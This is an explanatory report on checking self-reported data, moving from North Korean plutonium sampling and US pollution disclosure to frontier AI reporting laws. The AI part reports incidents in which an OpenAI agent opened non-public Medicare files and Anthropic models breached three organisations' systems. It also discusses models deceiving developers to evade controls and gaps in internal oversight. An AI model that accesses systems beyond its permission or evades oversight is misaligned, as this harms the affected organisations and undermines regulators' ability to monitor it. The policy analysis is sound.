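In May 1992 North Korea gave its first inventory of nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert such material to weapons. North Korea declared about 90 grams of plutonium and said it had separated this from damaged reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990.

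The IAEA then took its own samples. Inspectors wiped surfaces inside the plant with cloths and collected samples of the plutonium and the waste. Laboratories can tell from such samples when someone separated the plutonium. One form of the metal, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Separation removes the americium, which then starts to build up again. After t years, the ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 is approximately

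2^(t/14.3) − 1

or 5 per cent after one year, 10 per cent after two and 16 per cent after three. If North Korea had separated all its plutonium in 1990, every sample should have had a ratio of about 10 per cent in 1992.

The samples did not match North Korea's declaration. They indicated that it had separated plutonium in at least three years, 1989, 1990 and 1991, and the plutonium did not match the waste that supposedly came from the same operation. The IAEA concluded that North Korea probably had more plutonium than it had declared, but could not say how much. The difference might have been a few grams or several kilograms, and several kilograms would be enough for a bomb.

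To settle the amount, the IAEA asked for access to two sites near the plant, which American satellite photographs suggested were undeclared waste stores. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites. In February 1993 the IAEA formally demanded a special inspection, and in March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the basis for the inspections. The IAEA's board declared it in breach of its agreement and reported it to the United Nations Security Council, which called on it to comply but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June.

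The evidence got worse in the spring of 1994, when North Korea unloaded the fuel from its reactor without letting inspectors set aside the rods they needed to reconstruct the reactor's history. Under a deal with the United States that October, North Korea froze the reactor and the separation plant, but the deal postponed the full accounting until much later. The deal collapsed in 2002, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

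The sampling worked about as well as anyone could have hoped, since a few cloths exposed a false declaration within months. The next step failed because the IAEA had a right to demand access but no way to enforce it. The 1994 deal may still have been sensible, as it stopped production at the site for eight years, but inspectors never established how much plutonium North Korea had in 1992.

A regulator can also check a factory's reported releases against its other records, because the quantities have to add up. Suppose a factory buys 100 tonnes of solvent, puts 70 into its products and destroys 20. It must have released or stored the other 10. If it reports a release of 2 tonnes and has none in storage, 8 tonnes are unaccounted for. Before treating the gap as a sign of false reporting, an inspector should ask how accurate the records are. If the purchase figure could be off by 5 tonnes, a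 gap of 4 may just be an error in the records, but a gap of 8 is suspicious.

### Did the Toxics Release Inventory reduce pollution?

The Toxics Release Inventory requires factories to publish their releases but not to reduce them. Even so, EPA reported that releases fell by 44 per cent after reporting began, and by 58 per cent between 1988 and 2005. Many lawyers and officials concluded that disclosure alone could cut an industry's pollution at very little cost. EPA estimated in 2002 that each report took a firm just under 20 hours and cost it about $1,100.

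Case (2001), in *The Law and Economics of Environmental Information as Regulation*, reviews three early studies of how investors and firms responded to the data. In one, James Hamilton found that 436 listed companies lost an average of $4.1 million each in stock-market value on the day the data were first made public in June 1989. In another, Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen followed the 40 companies whose shares had fallen most and found that they later reduced their reported emissions more than others in their industries. These results fit the theory that investors punished polluters, which then cleaned up. But share prices fell most where the news was worse than expected, so some of these companies may have had an unusually bad year and would have improved anyway.

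The third study, by Madhu Khanna and two colleagues, examined chemical companies from 1989 to 1994. Companies whose share prices fell released less toxic waste at their own sites but sent more elsewhere, and the total they generated hardly changed.

*Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* treats this as evidence that the apparent success came mostly from changes in reporting. Firms could lower their figures by redefining a process so that it no longer counted, shifting releases to another company, or adopting a new estimation method. The article cites early studies in which actual releases were up to 2.5 times the reported ones. It also quotes a 2004 study by Don Grant and Andrew Jones, which concluded that such programmes had probably never had any net effect on manufacturers' environmental performance.

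A hypothetical factory reports 1,000 pounds of releases in the first year and 560 in the fifth, a fall of 44 per cent. We can't tell from the reported totals alone whether releases really fell or, if they did, whether reporting caused the fall.

| Where the 440 pounds went | Pounds | Did pollution fall? |
|---|---|---|
| A new formula gives a lower estimate | 120 | No |
| A contractor now releases the waste elsewhere | 100 | No |
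| A recycler now takes the waste | 140 | Probably, if the recycler is competent |
| The factory changed its process and makes less waste | 80 | Yes |

The real reduction is between 80 and 220 pounds, or 8 to 22 per cent. To find it, an analyst has to recalculate the first year with the new formula, follow the waste to its destination, and keep the list of chemicals and processes the same throughout.

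The chemical companies' off-site transfers were more than changes on paper, even though the companies did not generate less waste. Case points out that a large part of the transferred waste went to recycling and energy recovery, and Khanna and her colleagues thought the change had probably benefited society. People living near the factories also had less toxic waste released around them.

It is even harder to say how much of any real reduction the Inventory caused. Nobody had collected comparable figures before it began, so releases may already have been falling. Congress also tightened the rules on toxic air pollution in 1990, so some of the later reductions would have happened without the Inventory. The missing baseline also makes it difficult to prove that the Inventory had no effect. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* is right that supporters claimed too much, but the evidence is also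 too weak to support its conclusion that the Inventory does not cause firms to pollute less.

Comparing places can help when earlier data are missing. A 2010 study cited in the article found that health risks fell most in states that analysed the data and distributed the results. Those states may also have been stricter in other ways, but the finding suggests that publishing raw figures is not enough. Campaign groups used to turn the figures into rankings and maps, but most have stopped.

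The article also mentions a more successful disclosure rule, which required American water suppliers to mail their customers an annual report on water quality. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead (2008) estimated that the mailing reduced violations of drinking-water standards by 30 to 44 per cent among the suppliers it covered. Suppliers generally take the samples used to detect these violations, so independent readings would be useful too.

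### Fracturing disclosure and river water

Research on hydraulic fracturing has an advantage over research on the Toxics Release Inventory, because public agencies were measuring salt in rivers long before companies had to report anything about fracturing. Between 2010 and 2015, states began to require the operator of each newly fractured well to disclose its identity, the well's exact location and the chemicals used. Many people doubted that these rules would make fracturing safer, since companies could withhold trade secrets and some rules had no penalty for false reports.

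In *Internalizing Externalities* (2025), Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon tested whether the rules made rivers and other surface water cleaner. They combined records of 154,324 fractured wells in 16 states with 325,351 water measurements from 2006 to 2019. The measurements came from 2,209 watersheds, areas that drain to a common outlet. They tracked four substances abundant in wastewater from these wells: bromide, chloride, barium and strontium.

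The method is a larger version of the before-and-after comparison with controls, which here were nearby watersheds that had no fracturing. The researchers compared each monitoring station's readings with its earlier ones and allowed for rain, temperature and the month. Because states adopted their rules at different times, a nationwide change in technology or prices is unlikely to explain the result.

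After the rules took effect, concentrations fell by about 14 per cent relative to other watersheds in the same state and by about 9 per cent relative to closer ones in the same river basin. The closer ones are more similar, but some lie downstream and received part of the same pollution. With only higher-elevation watersheds as controls, the estimated fall was about 17 per cent. Bromide alone showed no clear change.

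Several checks by Bonetti and colleagues support a real effect. Salt levels usually jump 91 to 180 days after a company starts drilling, when a lot of wastewater comes to the surface, and this jump was 22 per cent smaller after the rules. Spills and other incidents became about 5 to 6 per cent less likely, although those data cover only four states and end in 2015. They found no similar improvement around conventional wells, which the rules did not cover, and no consistent change in pollutants that have little to do with fracturing, such as phosphorus. Companies drilled slightly fewer wells, but more than 90 per cent of the reduction in pollution came from cleaner operation.

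The rules reduced salt pollution even though the forms list the chemicals that companies inject, not the salty water that comes back up. Water quality improved about equally whether or not companies had switched to less toxic chemicals. The researchers attribute the improvement to public pressure. After the rules took effect, local newspapers wrote more about the environmental effects of fracturing, campaign groups gained volunteers and protests became more common. Water quality improved more in places with a local newspaper or an environmental group, and where listed companies, which face more scrutiny, owned more of the wells.

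Pressure may have worked because companies could afford the improvements. The study cites estimates of about $800,000 to make a well less likely to leak and $1.6 million to handle its wastewater properly, while the whole well costs $4 million to $12 million. Companies might have resisted if the only remedy had been to stop drilling.

This explanation conflicts with the view in *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* that persuasion rarely changes what companies do and that only legal consequences reliably work. The fracturing study has better data for its question because it measured pollution without relying on the companies' own reports. Most of the improvement appeared within two years, and it lasted with little further change. But the study covers one very controversial industry, and a rule about an obscure chemical may attract no protesters.

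The study has other limits. It covers surface water, so it does not show whether household wells like the one in Parker County became safer. Average levels of the four substances were already well below toxic levels, so the gain for human health may be small, although the researchers consider the reductions meaningful for river life. Many places had few measurements. Public anger could also have led to both the rules and cleaner drilling. The researchers found that public pressure rose only after the rules, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

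The size of the effect is also less certain than its direction. Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon's 2023 version of *Internalizing Externalities* estimated that strontium fell by 4.4 per cent and chloride by 17.8 per cent. The latest version, using the higher-elevation controls, estimates 12 per cent for strontium and 17 per cent for chloride. The chloride estimate hardly changed, as expected for the substance with the most measurements.

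### Who should measure

A firm can usually measure its own pollution most cheaply because it has staff on the site, knows when the process changes, and can take readings every hour. But it also has the most to gain from a low figure. Self-monitoring is often acceptable for routine data, provided that somebody else repeats a random sample of the readings. It is much harder to justify when one bad reading could close the plant.

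Paid auditors can bring skills that the regulator lacks, but experience in Gujarat suggests that their independence depends on who chooses and pays them, whatever their professional code requires. Firms may object that a randomly assigned auditor will not understand their process, so the regulator could draw at random from a list of auditors qualified in the industry.

If the regulator measures pollution itself, the firm can no longer choose who does it, but more inspections do not always help much. In a second Gujarat experiment, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same four economists doubled the inspection rate at a random set of factories, and compliance rose only slightly. Inspectors found fewer extreme violators on the extra visits, which were random, than on the visits officials had chosen, probably because officials already knew a good deal about which factories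 were worst.

But random visits also let an agency estimate how common violations are across the industry, which targeted visits don't. If officials find violations on 60 per cent of targeted visits and 10 per cent of random ones, their estimate for the industry should be 10 per cent. An agency that makes 100 visits a year could target 80 of them at the worst offenders and choose the other 20 at random. A sample of 20 is small, so the agency would have to combine results from several years to get a useful estimate.

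All three arrangements are better suited to checking a firm than to ambient monitoring. No single firm has much reason to pay for decades of measurements in a shared river. Public agencies therefore do most of this work, and Biber argues that they often do it badly. The programme to clean up Chesapeake Bay, for example, spent millions on monitoring without getting data good enough to show whether its policies had improved the water. Politicians gain little from funding such work because the public doesn't campaign for it. An agency's main task can also discourage monitoring. An agency that produces timber has a reason not to collect data on declining wildlife, because the data may force it to cut down fewer trees.

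Biber thinks the most promising solution is to give monitoring to a separate agency with no other task to protect. The US Geological Survey, which he discusses as an example, comes close. It measures rivers and groundwater but does not regulate the companies that pollute them.

Separating monitoring from regulation also has drawbacks. A monitoring agency may measure what interests its scientists rather than what the regulator needs to decide a case. The two agencies may both have to send staff to the same river and pay for separate laboratories. An agency that only collects data may also struggle to defend its budget, since it cannot point to a polluter it has stopped. When agencies share responsibility, it's possible that none will take charge. Biber himself describes how the United States failed to replace ageing environmental satellites in time, which observers blamed partly on poor coordination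 among the agencies.

One sensible division is for firms to take routine readings, assigned auditors to repeat some of them, and a separate body to measure air and water over the long term. The regulator would then have to state in writing which questions it needs that body to answer. A small programme that can't afford all this could start with random repeat readings, which are fairly cheap and show how far it can trust the rest of its data.

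### Signs that a reporting system is failing

None of these signs proves that anyone has cheated, but each is a good reason to look more closely.

- Many readings fall just below a legal limit and very few just above it. Real measurements rarely stop at a number that lawmakers chose.
- Repeat readings by an independent party are usually worse than the firm's own. Honest errors should go in both directions.
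- Figures hardly vary from year to year, although production does. Someone may be copying last year's form.
- Results are better on days when the firm expects a measurement. A few unannounced readings can test this.
- Reported pollution falls sharply in the year that a firm changes its method of estimation, sells a plant or hires a contractor.
- Related records do not add up, such as purchases, products and waste.
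- Auditors who report violations lose clients, while those who never find any gain them.
- Reported pollution falls for years, but air or water nearby does not improve. There may be another source, or the pollution may take a long time to clear, so this sign needs a careful comparison.
- Firms refuse access or leave questions blank, and nothing happens to them.
- Nobody can name a decision that would have been different without the reports. Either the regulator is not reading them or it has asked for the wrong information.

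## What frontier AI developers must report, and what stays unseen

Frontier AI developers know far more about their models than governments do. They run the training, hold the test results and can use a model internally before any customer sees it. Until recently they decided how much of this to disclose. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have now made some of the reporting compulsory. As with pollution, the value of these duties depends on the penalties for not reporting and on whether anyone checks the reports.

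### Four laws

The other American laws are patterned on California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The act, recorded in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines two groups of companies. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

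Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new model when it releases it, and must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must also publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must send the Office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and involves a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading human control.

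New York passed a different law and then rewrote it to match California's. The governor signed the original in December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. But the final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California's law does. It also requires large developers to file a statement naming themselves, their main owners and people officials can contact. The state will publish a list of companies that have filed and can impose a fine of $1,000 a day on those that have not, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*.

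Illinois followed in July 2026. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market, according to Dougherty's (2026) report on the signing. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that Illinois was the first to require yearly independent audits of large developers. Many of the details appear in the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the final text and differs from it in places.

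The EU AI Act is broader, and a Code of Practice explains how makers of general-purpose models can comply with it. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, puts the European threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American one. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the Code's chapter on safety and security. Meta declined, so it must show compliance another way. The European Commission can enforce these duties from August 2026.

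| Law | Who has to report | What they report | When | To whom | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Incidents, summaries of internal-use risk, framework, facts about new models | Incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger; summaries every three months by default | Office of Emergency Services; the public for frameworks and model reports | The Office reviews incident reports; no independent audit |
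| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | As in California, plus a statement of identity and ownership | Incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if life is in danger; summaries every three months by default | An office in the Department of Financial Services; the public | The office reviews incident reports; no independent audit |
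| Illinois SB 315 (in stages from January 2027) | Same thresholds | As in New York, plus audit findings | Incidents within 72 hours in the engrossed bill; audits yearly from 2028 | The state emergency agency and attorney general; the public | An independent auditor that the developer hires |
| EU AI Act and Code | Developers above 10^25 operations with a model on the EU market, unless exempt | Serious incidents, framework, detailed model reports | Incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; model reports when a model goes on the market | European AI Office | The AI Office, and outside evaluators for most new models |

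The American fines are small. A company counts as large if it earns at least $500 million a year, so California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2 per cent of a large company's annual revenue. New York can fine a company up to $3 million for repeat violations. Its original law allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat violations, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. Bad publicity would probably cost a well-known company more than any of these fines, but only if the public learned of the violation.

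Smaller frontier developers face even less pressure to report incidents. California and New York both require them to do so, but these fines apply only to large developers. A company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations could probably pay a fine, though the drafters may have wanted to spare start-ups.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether companies are complying. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from public records laws, and California will publish only anonymised totals, starting in January 2027. New York's first totals are due a year later. A total of zero could mean that nothing went wrong, that nobody noticed a problem, or that nobody filed a report.

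### The federal rule and the threat of pre-emption

The United States briefly had a national reporting duty. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report to the Commerce Department under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supplies for national defence. The order applied to models trained using more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to report what they were training or planned to train, how they protected the model's weights (the numbers produced by training, which someone would need to copy the model), and how the model performed in safety tests. In September 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the bureau had finished the rule.

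The order covered companies' plans, whereas none of the three states requires a company to report that it is about to train a particular model. New York's statement identifies the developer but not its models. The EU comes closer, because a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of when a model meets the threshold or the developer learns that it will. From 2025 onwards, the American reports would also have given officials dated answers to the same questions every quarter.

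The state laws may not last either. In December 2025, Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state regulation of AI, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. An executive order can direct federal lawyers to challenge a state statute, but it can't repeal one. Congress can override state law, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

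The states left room for a federal replacement. California can let companies meet its incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent or stricter federal rule. New York would still require copies of the incident reports, and Illinois's engrossed bill would accept a federal rule only if it also required independent audits. But if Congress pre-empted these laws without replacing them, officials would lose the reports.

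### Two late disclosures in 2026

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out computer tasks with little supervision) opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event.

For most of that time, OpenAI didn't know what its agent had done. If it found out on 1 August, it had been unaware for 44 days and then took 40 to tell the government. If it found out on 31 August, it had been unaware for 74 days and then took 10. Until the discovery, OpenAI and the government were in shared ignorance, or close to it, because any records the company had of the agent's actions were of little use until someone examined them. After the discovery there was an information asymmetry, because OpenAI knew what had happened and the government didn't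 yet.

A reporting deadline shortens only the second period. Even a rule that required notice within 24 hours of discovery would have left the Australian government uninformed for at least 45 days. To shorten the first period, a law would have to make companies review what their agents do, for instance by checking a sample of records every week. Without that requirement, a deadline that starts at discovery gives companies a small incentive not to look for problems.

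It is doubtful that any of the American laws would have required a report, even if all three had been in force. California recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its own developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

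Opening files on a health portal doesn't fit any of the first three unless someone was hurt. It fits the fourth only if the agent also deceived OpenAI and the risk of a catastrophe increased. New York and Illinois's engrossed bill use the same definition. The theft of a frontier model's weights would not count either if it caused no injury or catastrophe. The European Code, by contrast, gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights. The Medicare case might qualify under the Code, depending on how serious it was and whether an incident in Australia counts.

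Any report would also have gone to the wrong government. Under the four laws, developers report incidents to officials in California, New York, Illinois or Brussels, and none of the laws generally requires a developer to warn the organisation whose system its model entered. California's officials may share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the law does not list foreign governments.

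In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during misconfigured tests, in cases dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The dates don't show what kind of information deficit this was. If employees noticed the breaches in April, the company had information for three months that the public lacked. The deficit was mostly shared ignorance if someone first noticed them while reviewing old test records in July.

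California's incident reporting form must ask for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. The law doesn't require the form to ask when the company discovered the incident. Without that date, officials can't tell from the form whether the company met the 15-day deadline, which runs from discovery. The Office could fix this by adding a line for the discovery date.

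Both companies disclosed their cases even though state law probably did not require it, which counts in favour of voluntary disclosure. But outsiders cannot tell how many similar cases other companies have withheld or failed to notice.

### Models that companies use internally

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines what laws and bills in the United States and Europe require of internal deployment. Kwon and Casper argue that the same model can be riskier inside the company than outside. Researchers there often use "helpful-only" versions, built to comply with any request. An internal system may also read private code, start training runs or direct other AI systems, which a customer's chatbot cannot do. Users and journalists may notice when a public model misbehaves, but only employees can notice when an internal model does.

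They identify three gaps. Their comparison predates Illinois's law, which narrows one of them.

#### Scope

A law may not clearly cover internal systems. California and New York define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a model that never leaves the company needs no public transparency report. Large developers' frameworks must describe how they review risks before using a model "extensively internally", but neither law defines "extensively". The term probably covers a model that writes most of a company's code but not one that 40 researchers try for a week, and a company can argue about anything in between. Illinois's engrossed bill uses the same phrase. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the RAISE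 Act. It could use this power to define "extensively".

The missing definition matters less for the confidential summaries, which cover internal use of any extent. But companies must summarise only "any assessment" of catastrophic risk, so a company that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise, though it may then be breaking its own framework.

The revenue threshold leaves out some companies. Suppose a company raises $5 billion from investors, trains a very capable model, and uses it only for its own research. It sells nothing, so it has no revenue and is not a large developer. It therefore owes California no framework or summaries, even though all its activity is internal.

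European law may cover more, but its scope is less certain. Kwon and Casper point out that the AI Act applies to systems put into service for a company's "own use" and exempts only those built solely for scientific research. They argue that automating commercial AI development would not qualify. The rules for general-purpose models, however, apply when a developer places a model on the market. Kwon and Casper address this limit by citing a recital (an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble) that treats a model as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service.

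A developer could reply that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which Kodama and Chen quote, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The same recital also exempts some purely internal uses, but adds that models with systemic risk should always meet the relevant obligations. Kwon and Casper have the better reading for the largest models, although a recital has less legal force than an article and they acknowledge that key boundaries are untested.

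#### Assessment at fixed dates

Regulators usually assess a product at one point in time, but a company can change an internal system every day. Kwon and Casper describe a model that a company assesses in January and adjusts throughout February. By March it may be considerably more capable, but the company decides which changes are large enough to disclose.

Suppose a company treats a 10 per cent increase in some measured ability of its model as material, and that ability improves by 2 per cent every week. No weekly change comes near 10 per cent, but after 13 weeks the total increase is 1.02¹³ − 1, or about 29 per cent. This is a shifting baseline, as in fisheries. The company can avoid the problem by comparing each new version with one fixed, dated version instead of the previous week's.

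The texts have not closed this gap. California requires summaries every three months unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule and tells the Office. New York is slightly stricter because its office must approve any other schedule. The European Code names events that should prompt an update, such as giving the model more tools or more computing power to answer questions. Kwon and Casper consider this more direct than a fixed timetable, but the developer still judges whether the change undermines its earlier safety case.

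#### Information asymmetry

Regulators can't independently find out which internal systems exist or what they can do. Kwon and Casper use the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, as an example. It would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and weights. But officials would first have to know that the developer had a model worth examining, and they might have no way to know this if the model was purely internal. The bill's main sanction, a ban on releasing a model without complying, would have little effect on a company that doesn't plan to release it.

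New York's register partly solves this by identifying which companies officials should ask, but it won't list those companies' models. The confidential summaries contain more information but leave out the underlying test data, and Kwon and Casper found no independent way to verify them in California or New York.

Employees could fill some of the gap. California bars retaliation against staff who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents if they report a serious danger. Kodama and Chen add that the state's general law protects any California-based employee who reports a violation of SB 53. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, New York's final Act omits the whistleblower protection and audits that earlier drafts contained. Illinois has both, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists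 enhanced duties on internal whistleblower reporting among the law's distinctive features.

### Auditors and embedded evaluators

From January 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer must publish a summary of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The engrossed bill gives the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, and bars the developer from making payment depend on the result.

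These rules prevent the most blatant conflicts of interest, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement that led to many false readings in Gujarat. AI audits may be more reliable, since there are few companies and a scandal would ruin an auditor's reputation. Still, Illinois could remove most of the temptation to please the developer by copying Gujarat's remedy, which was to assign auditors and pay them from a central pool. New York already plans to charge large developers for the cost of administering its Act, and a similar charge could fund the pool.

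Under the engrossed bill, the auditor checks whether a company has complied with the law's section on frameworks, including the requirement to follow its own framework. A company that promises little can therefore pass easily, while one that makes strict, detailed promises is more likely to fail. The fines for breaking one's own framework create the same problem.

In May 2026 Senator Gounardes introduced a bill that would add yearly verification to New York's Act (New York State Senate, 2026). It improves on Illinois's engrossed text in several ways. Verifiers would say where a framework is too vague to check and whether the company's redactions were justified, and they would publish the summary themselves rather than leave that to the company. From 2029, only state-accredited verifiers could do the work, and the state could temporarily bar their staff from taking jobs with frontier developers.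 The company would still choose which accredited verifier to use.

According to Kodama and Chen, signatories to the European Code should engage independent evaluators for each new frontier model, unless it is about as safe as an earlier one, or safer. Under the Code, the recommended access is at least 20 working days before release, and evaluators may need versions with few safeguards. These evaluations help to find out what a model can do before customers get it, but they reveal little about how the company uses the model internally for the rest of the year.

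Evaluators who work inside a company could see much more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for such embedded evaluators in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) and committed Anthropic to having them. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. The closest precedent that Kwon and Casper mention is the nuclear industry, where inspectors from a government agency with legal powers work on site and have direct access to monitoring data. But an evaluator invited by a company can see only what the company allows, and the company can end the arrangement.

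The terms of the arrangement will determine whether the public learns anything. It would be more informative than any of the American statutes if evaluators can publish without the company's approval, choose which records to examine, and have a fixed contract that the company can't cancel after a bad finding. If they report only to management, outsiders would have to take the company's word that the arrangement is working.

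The White House accord of 29 September 2026, which Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, is more general. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor may learn a great deal under such an accord while the public learns only what the companies decide to publish. The accord could still be useful in states without AI laws and to boards that had no such committee.

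Both promises are too recent to judge by results. Early evidence that a company was keeping them would be a named evaluator or auditor, a published contract, and a first report with unwelcome findings.

State law could make such promises binding. If a large developer commits to embedded evaluators in its frontier AI framework, California can fine it for failing to have them. A promise made outside the framework still has some legal weight, because SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. It would be reasonable to ask why a company kept the promise out of its framework, though it may just be cautious.

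### Proposals for better reporting

Most proposals start with who should receive the information. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), Noam Kolt and colleagues propose that developers report safety-critical information to government, other developers and civil society, and tailor each report to its recipient. A regulator might get full test results, while rival companies might get only a warning about a newly discovered fault. This would help with the problem aviation had in the 1970s, when one airline's warning never reached another's pilots. To cover cases like Medicare, developers should also report to any organisation whose systems a model has entered.

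Matteo Pistillo and Charlotte Stix's *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) argues that dangerous capabilities usually have precursors, which companies should share with government AI safety institutes as soon as internal tests reveal them. One precursor might be the ability to do half the steps of a complex cyberattack. The institutes would protect the information more strictly as the capability approached a dangerous level. This would give officials time to prepare, which a report on the day of release does not. However, precursors are hard to identify in advance, and a company that tests less would have fewer to share.

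Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025) that reporting thresholds should be based on features of the company, such as its yearly spending on AI research and development, instead of the computing power used to train one model. Developers can improve a model by letting it use more computing power when it answers, which a training threshold doesn't measure. Many risks also come from how a company runs its research and protects its systems, rather than from any single model.

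A spending threshold would include the imaginary company with $5 billion and no revenue. It would also be harder to avoid by training several models just below 10^26 operations. But it might include companies that spend heavily on fairly harmless AI, and miss a small company that builds cheaply on somebody else's work. Regulators could use both thresholds, requiring companies to register based on their spending and choosing which tests they must report based on the model. The American laws already combine model size with company size, although they measure company size by revenue.

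Kwon and Casper set out options without choosing between them. A reporting duty could start when a system does work that the company relies on, has access to sensitive infrastructure, or runs with reduced safeguards. These criteria match the danger well, but officials would depend on the company to say whether a system met them. A threshold for the total computing power a model uses internally would be easier to verify but would track the danger less closely. They also consider continuous logs, which would capture the daily changes that quarterly summaries miss, but inspectors would need considerable expertise to interpret the logs.

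### Objections from industry

Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association said California's bill was "untethered to measurable standards" and its reporting duties were vague, according to Kiowa County Press' *California, New York could become first states to enact laws*. NetChoice, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, opposed New York's RAISE Act. Governor Hochul also wrote that the original version of the act lacked specificity, which is partly why the state rewrote it.

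Cost is a weak objection for large developers. Ten full-time employees at $300,000 each would cost $3 million a year, or 0.6 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. The vagueness of the duty is a much stronger objection. Companies can't tell when internal use becomes "extensive", so a careful one may report too much and a less scrupulous one can use the doubt to report nothing. The remedy is to define the duty more clearly rather than abolish it.

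Companies may also have to report one incident under four sets of deadlines and two or more definitions. This wastes effort and makes the data harder to combine, as happened with the well tests that different states required near gas drilling. A common form would help both companies and regulators.

Another objection is that audits have come too early. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, another trade group, has argued that no credible independent industry of AI auditors exists yet. It may be right, and a certificate from an unqualified auditor could be worse than none if people trusted it. But few firms will train auditors before there is work for them, and Illinois has allowed about 18 months. The state could treat the first round as a trial and have a second team repeat part of each audit to see how closely the results agree.

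Developers also have good reasons to keep some information secret. Kwon and Casper accept that test results and training methods are valuable trade secrets, and a regulator's files on the most capable internal models would attract thieves and foreign spies. California allows only officials who need the information to see it. A regulator without secure computers should probably read the most sensitive material on the company's premises. Illinois's engrossed bill allows companies to require this of auditors.

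A strict rule could also slow harmless research. If every experiment with a new model counted as internal deployment, a developer might have to file a report before its own safety team could test the model. Kwon and Casper raise this problem but do not resolve it. An exemption for testing in a sealed environment might avoid most of the delay. The exemption would end when the model gets access to the company's real systems.

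### What incident reports leave out

A regulator may learn from incident reports and whistleblowers that something went wrong. Kwon and Casper observe that neither shows normal internal operations, which they call the baseline for recognising a worrying change. In the stricter sense of a dated measurement, a baseline exists only if someone has recorded normal operations at a particular time.

Suppose a company reports two incidents in 2027 and six in 2028. If its agents did the same amount of work in both years, incidents became three times as common. If they did ten times as much work in 2028, the rate fell by 70 per cent, from 2 incidents to 0.6 for the same amount of work. If the company also doubled the share of agents' actions that it reviewed, it may have found some of the six only because it reviewed more.

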